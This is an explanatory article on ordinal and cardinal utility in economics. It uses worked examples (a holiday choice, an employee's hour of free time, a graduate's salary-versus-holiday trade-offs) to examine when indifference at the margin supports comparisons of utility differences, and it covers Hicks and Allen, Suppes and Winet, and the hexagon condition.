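# Ordinal and cardinal utility, and whether indifference at the margin can be restated as a comparison of utility differences

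## Rankings, magnitudes and the question about the margin

In economics and decision theory, a utility is a number that represents how a person values an option, such as a basket of goods, a job or a policy. An ordinal utility represents only how the person ranks the options. A preferred option gets a higher number, and the numbers have no other meaning. A cardinal utility also represents how the difference in value between two options compares in size with the difference between two others. The theory of consumer demand needs only ordinal utility. Questions about risk, fairness and public policy often seem to require cardinal utility, and economists, psychologists and philosophers have argued for about a century over when its use is justified. The distinction is particularly easy to miss at the margin, where a person gives up a little of one thing for a little of another.

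### From preferences to numbers

Utility theory starts with a person's preferences over a set of options. *Utility Theory* (Fishburn, 1968) builds on one relation, written x ≼ y, which holds when the person does not prefer x to y. If x ≼ y holds and y ≼ x does not, she strictly prefers y. If both hold, she is indifferent between them. If neither holds, some writers call the options incomparable. The standard theory excludes that case by assuming that the relation is complete, meaning that it holds in at least one direction for every pair. It also assumes that the relation is transitive, so that if x ≼ y and y ≼ z, then x ≼ z.

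A utility function u assigns a number to each option so that x ≼ y exactly when u(x) ≤ u(y). Every complete and transitive ranking of a finite list has such a function. Infinite sets need a further condition. Suppose someone ranks pairs of real numbers by the first number and uses the second only to break ties. Her ranking is complete and transitive, but no utility function represents it.

In this construction the preferences come first, and many different sets of numbers can represent them. Suppose a woman choosing where to spend a week off prefers the sea to the mountains and the mountains to home. Assigning 1 to home, 2 to the mountains and 3 to the sea represents her ranking, and so does assigning them 1, 2 and 100. Changing the numbers in this way is an increasing transformation, which keeps the order but may stretch the gaps unevenly. Fishburn states the general result by describing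 u as "unique up to order-preserving transformations". A positive affine transformation is far more restricted, because it multiplies every utility by the same positive constant and then adds a constant. For example, doubling 1, 2 and 3 and adding 10 gives 12, 14 and 16.

| Statement about her utilities | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 100 | 12, 14, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sea is above the mountains | true | true | true |
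| The gap from home to the sea is wider than the gap from the mountains to the sea | true | true | true |
| The gap from home to the mountains equals the gap from the mountains to the sea | true | false | true |
| The sea has three times the utility of home | true | false | false |

The wider-gap statement is true in every column because the gap from home to the sea contains the gap from the mountains to the sea, and no increasing transformation can change that. So economists overstate slightly when they say, as they often do, that differences have no meaning under ordinal utility. But the ranking doesn't determine which of two adjacent gaps is larger. The numbers 1, 2, 100 and the numbers 1, 99, 100 both represent her ranking perfectly, yet the upper gap is the larger one in the first set and the smaller one in the second.

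### The invariance test

Under the general test applied in the table, a claim about utility has content only if it stays true under every permitted relabelling. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, give the formal version: a statement about measured quantities is meaningful exactly when no admissible transformation of the numbers changes whether it is true. Sorting scales by their admissible transformations goes back to the psychologist S. S. Stevens, as *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) recounts. An ordinal scale permits every increasing transformation, while a cardinal scale, which measurement theorists call an interval scale, permits only positive affine ones.

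Temperature is the usual comparison, since a positive affine transformation converts Fahrenheit to Celsius. If yesterday's maximum was 100 °F and today's is 110 °F, the ratio is 1.10. In Celsius the readings are 37.8 and 43.3, and the ratio is 1.15. "Ten per cent hotter" therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. If three days have maxima of 60, 79 and 99 °F, the two rises are 19 and 20 degrees, so the first is 0.95 of the second. In Celsius the readings are 15.6, 26.1 and 37.2, and the ratio of the rises is again 0.95.

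Cardinal utility behaves in the same way. If v = au + b, with a > 0, then v(x) − v(y) = a[u(x) − u(y)]. The constant b cancels and every difference is multiplied by a, so the larger of two differences stays larger. Ratios of utility levels can change, just as ratios of temperatures can.

Whether a sum or an average is legitimate depends on the whole statement in which it occurs. Suppes and Zinnes show that it is meaningless to say that two days' maximum temperatures add up to more than a third day's. With readings of 1, 2 and 2 the claim is true, since 1 + 2 exceeds 2. If one degree is subtracted from each reading, it becomes false, since 0 + 1 does not exceed 1. But the claim that January's average maximum was higher than February's is meaningful, although computing an average involves addition. On an ordinal scale, even comparing averages is not legitimate. The numbers 1 and 3 have the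 same average as 2 and 2, but the averages differ if 3 is relabelled as 100.

With several people, it also matters whether each person's numbers may change independently. A level comparison is a claim that one person is better off than another, such as that Ana at home is better off than Ben by the sea. A unit comparison is a claim that one person's gain is larger than another's gain or loss, such as that Ana would gain more from a change of plan than Ben would lose. Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, describes lists of utility functions, one for each person, that represent the same facts about welfare and differ only in their unit, as kilograms differ from grams. If each person's scale can change separately, neither comparison passes the test, because multiplying Ben's numbers by a thousand can make his loss larger than Ana's gain. If everyone must share the multiplier a but may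 have a different constant b, unit comparisons pass and level comparisons fail. If everyone's numbers must undergo the same increasing transformation, level comparisons pass and unit comparisons generally fail. Whether any facts support such comparisons is a separate question, which the economist Lionel Robbins made into a famous dispute in the 1930s.

Suppes and Zinnes allow in a footnote that the test may be necessary for meaningfulness without being sufficient. Nebel, drawing on the economist Amartya Sen, raises a different worry about applying it to ethics. Doubling all the utilities might represent a world in which everyone is twice as well off, or the same world measured in units half the size. A rule that must treat the original and doubled numbers alike cannot distinguish these cases.

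The more important limit here is that the test takes the list of permitted relabellings as given. Nobody can recover that list from the numbers alone. As Suppes and Zinnes point out, to know a scale's type, one must know which empirical relations the numbers represent and which numerical relations represent them. The figures 1, 2 and 3 look the same whether they stand for a bare ranking or for equal steps. Anyone who makes a cardinal claim must therefore say which facts, beyond the ranking, rule out the other increasing transformations.

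### How demand theory gave up magnitudes

Early writers on utility assumed that it came in amounts. In 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed that the value of a small extra sum of money is inversely proportional to what a person already owns. Utility then grows as the logarithm of wealth, so each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility. In the 1870s William Stanley Jevons, Carl Menger and Léon Walras built theories of economic value on the utility of goods. Alfred Marshall's version became standard in English. In it, a consumer maximises total utility by spending until the marginal utility of each good, the extra utility from one more small unit, is proportional to its price.

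Textbook histories call Jevons, Menger and Walras cardinalists. The historian of economics Ivan Moscati disagrees. According to Bocconi University's *Were Jevons, Menger and Walras Really Cardinalists*, he argues that classical measurement meant finding the ratio of an object to a unit, which requires more than comparing differences. On his account, the modern notion of cardinal utility, which is unique up to positive affine transformations, came later. *How cardinal utility entered economic analysis* (Moscati 2013) dates its arrival to between 1909 and 1944, during the ordinal turn that supposedly displaced it.

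That turn began with the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, who adopted Francis Edgeworth's indifference curve, a line joining all the combinations of two goods between which a consumer is indifferent. A map of these curves resembles a contour map. The consumer's income and the prices of the goods determine a straight line of combinations she can just afford, and she buys the combination at which that line touches the highest curve it can reach. Finding that point requires the shapes and order of the curves, but not their heights. Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part I*, point out that successive curves could be numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 or 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, and that no consumer behaviour could favour one series over another.

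Pareto never rebuilt the rest of his theory on this basis. The Russian economist Eugen Slutsky did so in 1915, but his article had little influence for years, and Hicks and Allen independently arrived at much the same theory. Their central step was to replace marginal utility with the marginal rate of substitution, the amount of one good that would just compensate a person for losing a marginal unit of another. Marshall's condition for the best purchase then becomes a condition on observable trades, namely that the marginal rate of substitution must equal the ratio of the two prices.

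Hicks and Allen also had to abandon diminishing marginal utility. If a person always prefers more of a good to less, the functions √x, x and x² all represent her ranking of different amounts, but marginal utility falls in the first, stays constant in the second and rises in the third. They replaced diminishing marginal utility with a condition on the shape of the indifference curves: as a person substitutes one good for another, she needs increasing amounts of the first to make up for each further unit of the second she gives up. Hicks (1939) shows in *Value and Capital* that, depending on how two goods are related, each can have diminishing marginal utility while the indifference curves violate this condition.

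Hicks and Allen credit Pareto with demonstrating the "immeasurability of utility". Five years later Hicks was more careful. He argued that economists do not need quantities of utility to explain what happens in markets, so by Occam's razor they do better without them, but that Pareto's argument does not refute anyone who has other grounds for believing in such quantities. The later statement seems the right one. Pareto showed that an indifference map does not determine magnitudes of utility, which leaves open whether there is some other source of evidence about them.

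### Three claims inside ordinalism

Ordinalism, the doctrine that economics should admit only ordinal utility, can look like a single thesis. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, divide it into three:

- Representation: a utility function is merely a formal representation of preferences.
- Ranking: preferences are merely a disposition to put options in order.
- Choice: choices merely inform an observer of how a person's preferences order the options.

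Baccelli and Mongin object to the familiar argument that utility is only ordinal because it only represents preference. They say this assumes that preference is only a ranking. Suppose a person can judge that she prefers hot chocolate to coffee more intensely than she prefers tea to herbal tea. If such judgements are part of her preferences, a utility function can represent them too, and it will then contain more than an order while still only representing preference. They find the assumption in *Value and Capital*, where Hicks sets out to restrict the concept of utility and, by using only the indifference map, also restricts the concept of preference.

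Economists have differed in which of these claims they rejected. Most early economists took utility to be a felt satisfaction, which contradicts the representation claim. Pareto noticed that a consumer might compare two changes, say from x to w and from z to y, and judge which would satisfy her more, but he set such comparisons aside as too imprecise for science. In 1934 the Polish economist Oskar Lange took them up, and so gave up the ranking claim. He kept the choice claim, since he and his followers looked to introspection for the evidence. The philosopher Patrick Suppes later rejected both the ranking and choice claims but kept the representation claim. He held that suitably designed choices, including choices between gambles, could reveal differences in preference.

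The only combination ruled out is accepting the ranking claim while rejecting the choice claim, because if preferences contain only an order, choices can reveal nothing more. Anyone arguing for cardinal utility therefore has to explain what a person's preferences contain besides a ranking, and anyone arguing from choices must also explain how those choices reveal it.

### The question about the margin

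Hicks and Allen admitted that their marginal rate of substitution was what economists had long called the ratio of two marginal utilities. They dropped the old name because, once economists speak of two marginal utilities, the two have an almost irresistible tendency to "wander apart". Someone discusses one marginal utility by itself, or divides the marginal utility of one good in one situation by that of another good in a different situation, and neither has any meaning in an ordinal theory.

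An employee is offered extra pay for giving up an hour of free time each week. She would refuse £19, accept £21, and be indifferent at £20. This is a marginal indifference, meaning that she is indifferent between keeping what she has and giving up a little of one thing for a little of another. One might restate it as the claim that the utility she would lose with the hour equals the utility she would gain from the £20, and might then infer that the hour is worth more utility to her than £10 would be. This inference is a utility-difference comparison, a claim that the utility gap between two options exceeds the gap between two others.

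But the employee compared only her present arrangement with one altered arrangement, and reported that she ranked them equally. The restatement involves two utility differences, and we have to specify which options each difference is between. Does indifference at the margin determine which difference is larger, or does the restatement add information she never gave?

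## What indifference at the margin says about utility differences

### Why the trading rate is ordinal

Suppose a woman has x apples and y pears, and the function u(x, y) represents her ranking of such combinations, or bundles. Let u₁ be the marginal utility of apples, the rate at which u rises as she gets more apples while her pears stay the same, and let u₂ be the marginal utility of pears. A small change of dx apples and dy pears alters her utility by approximately u₁dx + u₂dy. If she is indifferent to the change, that sum is zero, and rearranging it gives

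−dy/dx = u₁/u₂.

The left side is her marginal rate of substitution, here in pears per apple, and the right side is the ratio of her two marginal utilities. If u = xy, for example, then u₁ = y and u₂ = x, so her rate is half a pear per apple when she has four apples and two pears.

Now relabel her utilities with an increasing transformation f, which for this purpose must be smooth and have a positive slope f′. By the chain rule of calculus, the marginal utility of apples becomes f′(u)u₁ and that of pears becomes f′(u)u₂. The transformation may stretch the scale more at some levels than at others, but at any one bundle she has only one level of utility, so the same factor multiplies both marginal utilities and cancels:

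f′(u)u₁ / f′(u)u₂ = u₁/u₂.

Every such relabelling therefore gives the same marginal rate of substitution, so marginal indifference is an ordinal fact. According to lecture notes from Simon Fraser University, it follows that neither marginal utility can describe behaviour by itself, although their ratio can.

The rate can be defined without a utility function. In the mathematical second part of their article, Hicks and Allen assume that at each bundle there is a single direction of small change to which the person is indifferent, and they define the rate as the limiting ratio of the two increments that just compensate for each other. They need this assumption because complete and transitive preferences do not guarantee an exact rate. *Marginal Utility Matters* argues that many people have only a band of rates.

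### Increments at different bundles

Some comparisons of marginal utilities at different bundles are harmless, although Hicks and Allen warned against making them. The functions xy, ln(xy) and −1/(xy) represent the same ranking of bundles that contain some of each fruit, and they give the following marginal utilities of apples.

| Utility function | 4 apples, 2 pears | 2 apples, 4 pears | 4 apples, 4 pears |
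|---|---|---|---|
| xy | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| ln(xy) | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| −1/(xy) | 1/32 | 1/16 | 1/64 |

The bundles (4, 2) and (2, 4) lie on the same indifference curve, because xy is 8 at both. In every row, the marginal utility of apples at (4, 2) is half that at (2, 4). The bundle (4, 4) lies on a higher curve, and its comparison with (4, 2) differs by row. An extra bit of apple adds twice as much utility at (4, 4) as at (4, 2) under xy, the same amount under ln(xy), and half as much under −1/(xy).

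The factor f′(u), which depends only on the level of utility, again explains this. It is the same at two bundles on one indifference curve, so it cancels. At bundles on different curves, the two factors can be any two positive numbers, so a suitable relabelling can produce any ratio. To first order, then, increments can be compared ordinally only if they start from the same utility level.

The comparison within an indifference curve also corresponds to a choice the woman could make. She is indifferent between (4, 2) and (2, 4), but if a hundredth of an apple were added to each, she would prefer (2.01, 4) to (4.01, 2). The addition to (4, 2) would have to be about two hundredths to make her indifferent again. However, she clearly prefers (4, 4) to (4, 2) and would still do so whichever of them received the extra hundredth, so her choice between them reveals nothing about the size of the utility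 increments.

Hicks was therefore too strict when he wrote in a footnote that the ratio of two goods' marginal utilities makes no sense if the two are taken at different sets of quantities. The marginal utility of apples at (4, 2) equals the marginal utility of pears at (2, 4) under all three functions. His warning holds when the two sets of quantities lie on different indifference curves.

Marginal rates of substitution can be compared across indifference curves. Her rate is half a pear per apple at (4, 2) and one pear per apple at (4, 4). Both figures are ordinal, so it is an ordinal fact that she would give up more pear for an apple at (4, 4). This does not imply that an apple adds more to her utility there, because the rate measures an apple's value in pears, and she has more pears to spare at (4, 4). Under −1/(xy), for example, the marginal utility of apples is lower at (4, 4) than at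 (4, 2), but the marginal utility of pears falls by a larger proportion.

### Trades of a definite size

The statement about first-order increments is only approximately true of actual trades, because they are not infinitesimally small. There is also an exact rule, which requires no calculus. Let a, b, c and d be four options, ranked in that order from best to worst. They can be divided into two pairs in three ways, and the table shows the utility gaps within each pair under three sets of utilities that all represent the ranking.

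| Utilities of a, b, c, d | a–d against b–c | a–b against c–d | a–c against b–d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 3 > 1 | 1 = 1 | 2 = 2 |
| 10, 3, 2, 1 | 9 > 1 | 7 > 1 | 8 > 2 |
| 4, 3, 2, −10 | 14 > 1 | 1 < 12 | 2 < 13 |

The gap from a to d contains the gap from b to c, so it is larger in every row. The gaps a–b and c–d are separate, while a–c and b–d partly overlap. In both cases, which gap is larger depends on the numbers.

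Suppose one improvement goes from p up to q and another goes from r up to s. The utility difference between p and q is at least as large as that between r and s under every increasing transformation if and only if the first improvement contains the second, meaning that q is at least as good as s and p is no better than r.

One half of the proof follows by subtraction. If u(q) ≥ u(s) and u(p) ≤ u(r), then u(q) − u(p) ≥ u(s) − u(r) for any values of u.

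For the other half, if p–q does not contain r–s, then some permitted relabelling makes r–s the larger gap. Either s is better than q, or r is worse than p. If s is better than q, we can keep every utility up to u(q) as it is and multiply all distances above u(q) by a large number K. This preserves the order and leaves the gap p–q unchanged. If r was at or below q, it stays where it was while s moves up, and if r was above q, its distance from s is multiplied by K. Either way, r–s exceeds p–q once K is large enough. If instead r is worse than p, the same stretching applied below u(p) has the same effect.

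The same-level rule is a special case. When two improvements start from equally good options, one must contain the other, so the larger improvement is the one whose end point the person prefers. On the scale xy, an extra apple takes the woman from 8 to 10 at (4, 2) and from 8 to 12 at (2, 4), so her gain at (2, 4) is larger on every scale. For whole apples, however, only the order of the gains is the same on every scale. The gain at (4, 2) is 0.50 of the gain at (2, 4) under xy and 0.55 of it under ln(xy). The ratio settles at one half across scales only as the increments shrink.

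Baccelli (2023), in *Ordinal utility differences*, builds this rule into a general definition that also covers changes for the worse and counts any improvement as larger than any deterioration. He finds that in 8 of the 24 possible strict rankings of four options, the change between one given pair and the change between the other are incomparable. That makes ordinal utility look more informative about differences than it is, because in 12 of the 24 rankings one change is an improvement and the other a deterioration, so the comparison is trivial. In the other 12, both changes go in the same direction, which is the case people usually argue about, and the ranking settles the comparison in 4 of them.

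Even so, the comparisons of utility differences that the ranking does settle satisfy all the usual structural requirements except completeness. One of these requirements, concatenation, says that if each stage of a two-stage change is at least as large as the matching stage of another, the whole change must be at least as large too. Baccelli recounts that in 1938 Paul Samuelson called this an arbitrary restriction on preferences, but Baccelli shows that the differences settled by containment satisfy it automatically. On this account, the assumption that takes a theorist from ordinal to cardinal utility is that every pair of differences can be compared, including pairs that lie side by side or partly overlap. The ranking does not settle those pairs, so Fishburn, who wants all differences to be comparable, introduces a separate relation between pairs of options.

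Baccelli credits earlier work by Blau, Mayston and Pivato for the observation that a ranking carries some information about utility differences. He also quotes Mayston's 1974 remark that, once this information exists, analysts still have to ask whether they need to use it.

### The employee's hour

Restating the employee's indifference between an hour of free time and £20 in terms of utility differences involves two further options. One is the bare loss, in which she gives up the hour and receives nothing. The other is the bare bonus, in which she keeps the hour and receives £20.

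On one reading, the restatement compares two improvements on losing the hour and getting nothing for it. Getting the hour back would return her to the present arrangement, and getting £20 would give her the deal she was offered. She ranks those two outcomes equally, so the two improvements are equal on every utility scale that fits her ranking, and the restatement adds nothing to what she reported.

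On another reading, it compares what she would lose by giving up the hour unpaid with what she would gain from £20 on top of her present arrangement. The first gap runs from losing the hour without pay up to her present position, and the second runs from there up to having the extra £20 as well. If these three options have utilities 0, 10 and 20, the gaps are equal. But utilities of 0, 10 and 12 fit her answer just as well, and so do 0, 10 and 100. Saying that the gaps are equal is a cardinal claim, and her answer doesn't support it.

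The inference that the hour is worth more utility than £10 also has two readings, and only one follows from her choices. Since she would refuse even £19, she ranks losing the hour and receiving £10 below her present arrangement, but above losing the hour with no compensation. If she had lost the hour without compensation, getting it back would therefore raise her utility by more than receiving £10 would. Her refusal doesn't show whether losing the hour from her present arrangement would lower her utility by more than a £10 bonus would raise it.

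This is consistent with the same-level rule, even though the loss and the bonus both start from the present arrangement, because the comparison holds only to first order. On any smooth scale with a positive slope, the loss will exceed the gain if the hour and the £10 are shrunk far enough in proportion. But for any fixed trade, however small, there is a scale steep enough just above her present position to reverse the comparison. The marginal restatement is therefore exact in the limit, but for an actual hour and actual pounds it is safe only if something other than her ranking rules out abrupt changes in the scale's slope nearby.

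### Diminishing marginal utility and diminishing rates

The containment rule explains why Hicks and Allen had to give up diminishing marginal utility. That principle compares the utility gap between one apple and two with the gap between two and three. Neither gap contains the other, so no ranking can establish the principle, although an analyst may add it as a further assumption. Hicks and Allen replaced it with a diminishing marginal rate of substitution, which means only that a person gives up fewer and fewer pears for each further apple as she moves along one indifference curve. This condition is ordinal because it compares only rates of trade. It makes the curves bow towards the origin.

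Even so, textbooks often explain the shape of indifference curves by diminishing marginal utility. In University of Minnesota Libraries' *Indifference Curves*, a consumer is indifferent between two books with 120 doughnuts and three books with 84, and the text attributes the flattening of her curve to diminishing marginal utility. Macmillan's *Indifference Curves and Consumer Choice* gives the same explanation for a consumer who exchanges restaurant meals for rooms. Dittmer (2005) writes in *Diminishing marginal utility in economics textbooks* that many introductory books derive the law of demand from diminishing marginal utility, while intermediate and graduate books derive it from ordinal preferences and a diminishing rate of substitution. Dittmer objects that the two approaches are not interchangeable, because neither property implies the other.

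McGraw Hill's *The marginal rate of substitution* supplies the algebra. Write u₁₁ for the rate at which the marginal utility of apples changes as she gets more apples, u₂₂ for the corresponding rate for pears, and u₁₂ for the rate at which more of one fruit changes the marginal utility of the other. When both marginal utilities are positive, the rate of substitution is diminishing exactly when

2u₁u₂u₁₂ − u₂²u₁₁ − u₁²u₂₂ > 0.

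If marginal utility diminishes for both goods, u₁₁ and u₂₂ are negative and the last two terms help to satisfy the condition, but a sufficiently negative u₁₂ can outweigh them. Suppose a consumer's utility from x units of butter and y units of margarine is 10x + 10y − x² − y² − 3xy. The first unit of butter adds 9 and the second adds 7 if she has no margarine, or 6 and 4 if she has one unit of it. Marginal utility therefore diminishes for butter, and by symmetry for margarine. Suppose also that both goods have the same price and she can afford two units in all. At one unit of each, her rate of substitution equals the ratio of the prices, as the condition for the best purchase requires. But that purchase gives a utility of 15, the lowest she can get by spending all the money, while two units of either good alone give 16.

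A counterexample in the opposite direction is easier to construct. The function x²y² represents the same ranking as xy, so its indifference curves have the usual shape, but the marginal utility of each good rises with its quantity.

None of the three second-order rates in McGraw Hill's condition is ordinal. Hicks and Allen show this for u₁₂, which Pareto and Edgeworth had used to classify two goods as complements if more of one raised the marginal utility of the other, and as competitors if more of one lowered it. Apples and pears are complements under xy, unrelated under ln(xy) and competitors under −1/(xy), though the woman's preferences are the same throughout. The sign of the complete expression, however, stays the same when f(u) replaces u. Each second-order rate acquires an extra term containing f″, the rate at which the slope of f changes, but in the complete expression these terms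 add up to f′²f″ multiplied by 2u₁²u₂² − u₁²u₂² − u₁²u₂², which is zero. This leaves the original expression multiplied by f′³, which is positive because f′ is positive.

The textbook explanation works when u₁₂ is zero, so that utility is a sum of one term for each good. Diminishing marginal utility for both goods then guarantees a diminishing marginal rate of substitution. But not every ranking can be represented by a utility function of this form, and when one can, the explanation depends on choosing that function over others that represent the same ranking.

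Economists took some time to find the right ordinal substitute. Hicks and Allen report that Pareto, besides requiring curves of the usual shape, at first required the rate to change in the same direction when a person received more of one good without giving up any of the other. This condition is also ordinal and looks like an equally good translation of the old principle, but people buy less of some goods as their incomes rise, and the condition would exclude these inferior goods.

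Hicks defended the diminishing rate without appealing to satisfaction. People do settle on particular purchases, and they could not settle at a point like the even split of butter and margarine, where a move in either direction is an improvement. The rate must therefore be diminishing wherever a consumer settles. Hicks extended this to all the points in between by assuming that the curves have no kinks there, which he defended as the simplest assumption available. With many goods, the rate must diminish for every possible combination of substitutions, and Hicks did not think introspection could establish that.

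## Measuring utility differences from sure choices

A ranking of options doesn't determine how many of the utility differences between them compare, including any two adjacent ones. Comparing these requires more evidence or another assumption, and economists have tried both without involving risk. Some proposed that people can rank changes as well as options. Others assumed additive separability, meaning that an option's utility is a sum of one term for each of its features, and derived utility differences from ordinary indifferences.

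### Ranking the changes

In this literature, a transition is a move from one basket of goods to another. Pareto had set aside comparisons of transitions. Lange revived them and argued that a person who can rank transitions has a cardinal utility function. Moscati traces the modern concept of cardinal utility to the debate over transitions, which was most intense between 1934 and 1938. He credits Samuelson with a pivotal role in defining and popularising the concept.

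Lange's proof was unsound. According to Baccelli and Mongin, the mathematician Franz Alt was prominent among those who showed this, and in 1936 he supplied axioms that made a proof possible. Alt started from a relation between pairs of options: a person's preference for w over x is at least as strong as her preference for y over z. Given his axioms, there is a utility function u for which this relation holds exactly when

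u(w) − u(x) ≥ u(y) − u(z).

The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch had written down a similar relation ten years earlier, but without a proper set of axioms.

A few comparisons of this kind do not make utility cardinal. Suppose the woman choosing where to spend a week off says she prefers the sea to the mountains more strongly than she prefers the mountains to home. This rules out the utilities 1, 99, 100 for home, the mountains and the sea. But 1, 2, 4 and 1, 2, 100 both fit, and no positive affine transformation turns one into the other.

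Suppes and Winet (1955), in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, give eleven axioms that fix the scale. Several, such as concatenation, require consistency. Others require a rich supply of options. Any two options must have a midpoint in utility, and a finite number of small steps must cover any larger difference.

If we assign 0 to home and 1 to the sea, an option midway between them gets ½, one midway between that option and home gets ¼, and further halving locates every other option to any desired precision. Only the 0 and the 1 are arbitrary. Suppes and Winet considered the midpoint axiom realistic because psychologists were already asking people to pick out a tone halfway between two others.

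One of the eleven axioms makes the difference between x and y equal to the difference between y and x, which suits distances better than preferences. Baccelli and Mongin object that it would leave a person indifferent between moving up the utility scale and moving down it. Suppes's later work uses a more sensible rule about reversals. If going from x to w is at least as great an improvement as going from z to y, then going back from y to z must be at least as good as going back from w to x.

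### What a trade reveals

R. G. D. Allen, Hicks's co-author, had objected to Lange in 1935 that a ranking of transitions "cannot be expressed in terms of the individual's acts of choice". He thought only introspection, or asking other people about their experiences, could support such a ranking.

Suppes and Winet describe an experiment that would produce such choices. A housewife owns none of six household appliances of about the same price. The experimenter gives her two of them at random, say a toaster and a waxer, and offers to exchange the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. If she trades the toaster, Suppes and Winet infer that the utility gap between the waffle iron and the toaster is at least as large as the gap between the blender and the waxer. A series of exchanges could compare every gap with every other. The axioms require that there always be further midpoints,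 so six appliances cannot satisfy them exactly, but a longer list would come closer.

She may dislike both trades. The experimenter must then force her to make one, and someone who shares Allen's doubts might deny that this is a real choice. Baccelli and Mongin reply that experiments on decision-making always put people in artificial situations and give them instructions, and that economists accept the results of famous experiments with gambles that are no less strange. They also point out that forcing is unnecessary, because the experimenter can use the rule about reversals to infer how she compares two losses from which of the corresponding improvements she prefers. They concede that she needs some material reason to answer truthfully, but doubt that this is harder to arrange than in other experiments.

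The reply disposes of the claim that no choice could bear on transitions. What the housewife's choice reveals is less clear. The philosopher Donald Davidson, then a colleague of Suppes and Winet, pointed out to them that she can be seen as choosing between two pairs of appliances. One trade leaves her with the waffle iron and the waxer, and the other leaves her with the toaster and the blender. If she makes the first, her choice shows that

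u(waffle iron, waxer) ≥ u(toaster, blender).

This is an ordinary ranking of pairs. To turn it into a comparison of differences, we have to assume additive separability, which means that the utility of a pair is the sum of the utilities of its members. We can then move the toaster's utility to one side and the waxer's to the other.

The assumption of additive separability can easily fail. Suppose the second offer were an electric broiler in place of the waxer. Accepting it would leave her with a toaster and a broiler, both of which brown bread, and she might refuse for that reason alone. An observer who relied on the assumption would conclude that she sees little difference between a broiler and a waxer, when she might greatly prefer the broiler if she had no toaster.

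Suppes and Winet accept that their axioms, on Davidson's reading, apply only to goods that are neither complements nor competitors. They see the experiment as a way to test this, and quote Samuelson's complaint that economists had built the assumption into their handling of the data without checking it. Baccelli and Mongin report that ten years later Suppes still knew of no experiment that had used either trades or payments to measure utility differences.

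So Allen was wrong to say that only introspection could support comparisons of transitions, but choices can do so only with an assumption that introspection does not need. Suppes and Winet thought introspection a sound basis for measuring utility differences in welfare economics. Researchers can also combine choices with survey ratings, response times or willingness to pay, and Gerasimou's *Simple preference intensity comparisons* gives a testable condition on such combined data. His model includes utility differences as a special case, but in general its numbers are only ordinally unique, so a person can compare the intensity of her preferences consistently without having a cardinal utility.

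### Chaining indifferences

If additive separability is needed anyway, it is simpler to apply it directly to a person's ranking of options. Suppose a graduate is comparing jobs that differ only in salary and days of holiday. She is indifferent between £30,000 with 25 days and £36,000 with 20 days. She is also indifferent between £36,000 with 25 days and £44,000 with 20 days. Write s for the utility of salary, in thousands of pounds, and h for the utility of holiday. Then

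s(30) + h(25) = s(36) + h(20)

s(36) + h(25) = s(44) + h(20).

Rearranging both equations gives

s(36) − s(30) = h(25) − h(20) = s(44) − s(36).

The rise from £30,000 to £36,000 adds as much utility as the rise from £36,000 to £44,000, because each exactly makes up for losing the same five days of holiday. If £44,000 with 25 days is as good to her as £55,000 with 20 days, the rise from £44,000 to £55,000 is a third equal step. A shorter period, such as one day, would give smaller steps and a finer scale.

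The steps grow from £6,000 to £8,000 to £11,000, so the marginal utility of salary is diminishing. Hicks and Allen had to give up the principle of diminishing marginal utility, but here it follows from a ranking and additive separability together.

The same reasoning applies at the margin. If utility is additively separable, the marginal utility of salary, s′, depends only on salary, and the marginal utility of holiday, h′, depends only on holiday. The salary she would give up per day for a little more holiday is then h′/s′. Suppose that with 25 days' holiday this rate is £1,200 a day at a salary of £33,000 and £1,600 a day at £40,000. Since h′ is the same in both cases, the marginal utility of salary at £40,000 is 1,200/1,600, or three quarters, of what it is at £33,000. The two jobs lie on different indifference curves, so this comparison would have no meaning without additive separability.

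Additive separability also settles the question left open about the employee who would give up an hour of free time for £20. If free time and pay contribute separately to her utility, losing the hour unpaid would lower her utility by exactly as much as a £20 bonus would raise it if she kept the hour. The loss would therefore lower her utility by more than a £10 bonus would raise it.

In the graduate's case, the five days of holiday can serve as a measuring rod only if they add the same utility at each salary being compared. The American economist Irving Fisher also compares his unit of utility to a yardstick, in *Mathematical investigations in the theory of value and prices*. The unit gives uniform results only if the utility of each good is independent of the quantities of the others, just as anyone who uses a yardstick must assume that its length doesn't depend on where it is or on changes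 in the length of other things.

### Testing whether the features are separate

We need further answers from the graduate, beyond her first two, to tell whether the rod keeps its length. Suppose she is also indifferent between £36,000 with 25 days and £30,000 with 31 days. Let £30,000 with 20 days have a utility of 0, and let the first five extra days add 1. Additive separability then implies the following utilities.

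| Salary | 20 days | 25 days | 31 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| £30,000 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| £36,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| £44,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The jobs offering £36,000 with 31 days and £44,000 with 25 days both have a utility of 3. She has never compared them, but if her preferences are additively separable, she must be indifferent between them. If she prefers one to the other, no additive utility function fits her ranking.

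Economists call this test the hexagon condition. On a graph of salary against holiday, six jobs surround the one in the middle of the table: the two worth 1, the two worth 3 and the other two worth 2. A line of equal salary, a line of equal holiday or an indifference curve joins each job to the next. The hexagon closes only if the two jobs worth 3 lie on the same indifference curve.

*Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (Debreu 1983, first published in 1960) takes the condition from a theorem in geometry by Gerhard Thomsen and Wilhelm Blaschke. They showed that a continuous distortion of a surface can turn three families of curves into three families of parallel straight lines exactly when every such hexagon closes. In the graduate's case, the three families are the lines of equal salary, the lines of equal holiday and the indifference curves. If the hexagons close, we can stretch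 the salary axis and the holiday axis separately until the indifference curves become straight and parallel. Distances along the stretched axes are then the utilities s and h.

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey independently developed a similar theory in 1964. Their version of the test, double cancellation, works with preferences as well as indifferences, which makes it easier to apply to actual choices. *A Model of Riskless Choice* (Adams and Fagot, 1956) describes an experiment that shows what the test adds. Subjects played employers choosing between candidates for executive jobs. The experimenters had rated each candidate at one of four levels for intelligence and one of four for ability to handle people. The sixteen candidates make 120 pairs. In 84 of them, one candidate is at least as good in both respects and better in one, so the choice is easy to predict.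 Additive separability makes a difference in the other 36, where each candidate is better in one respect.

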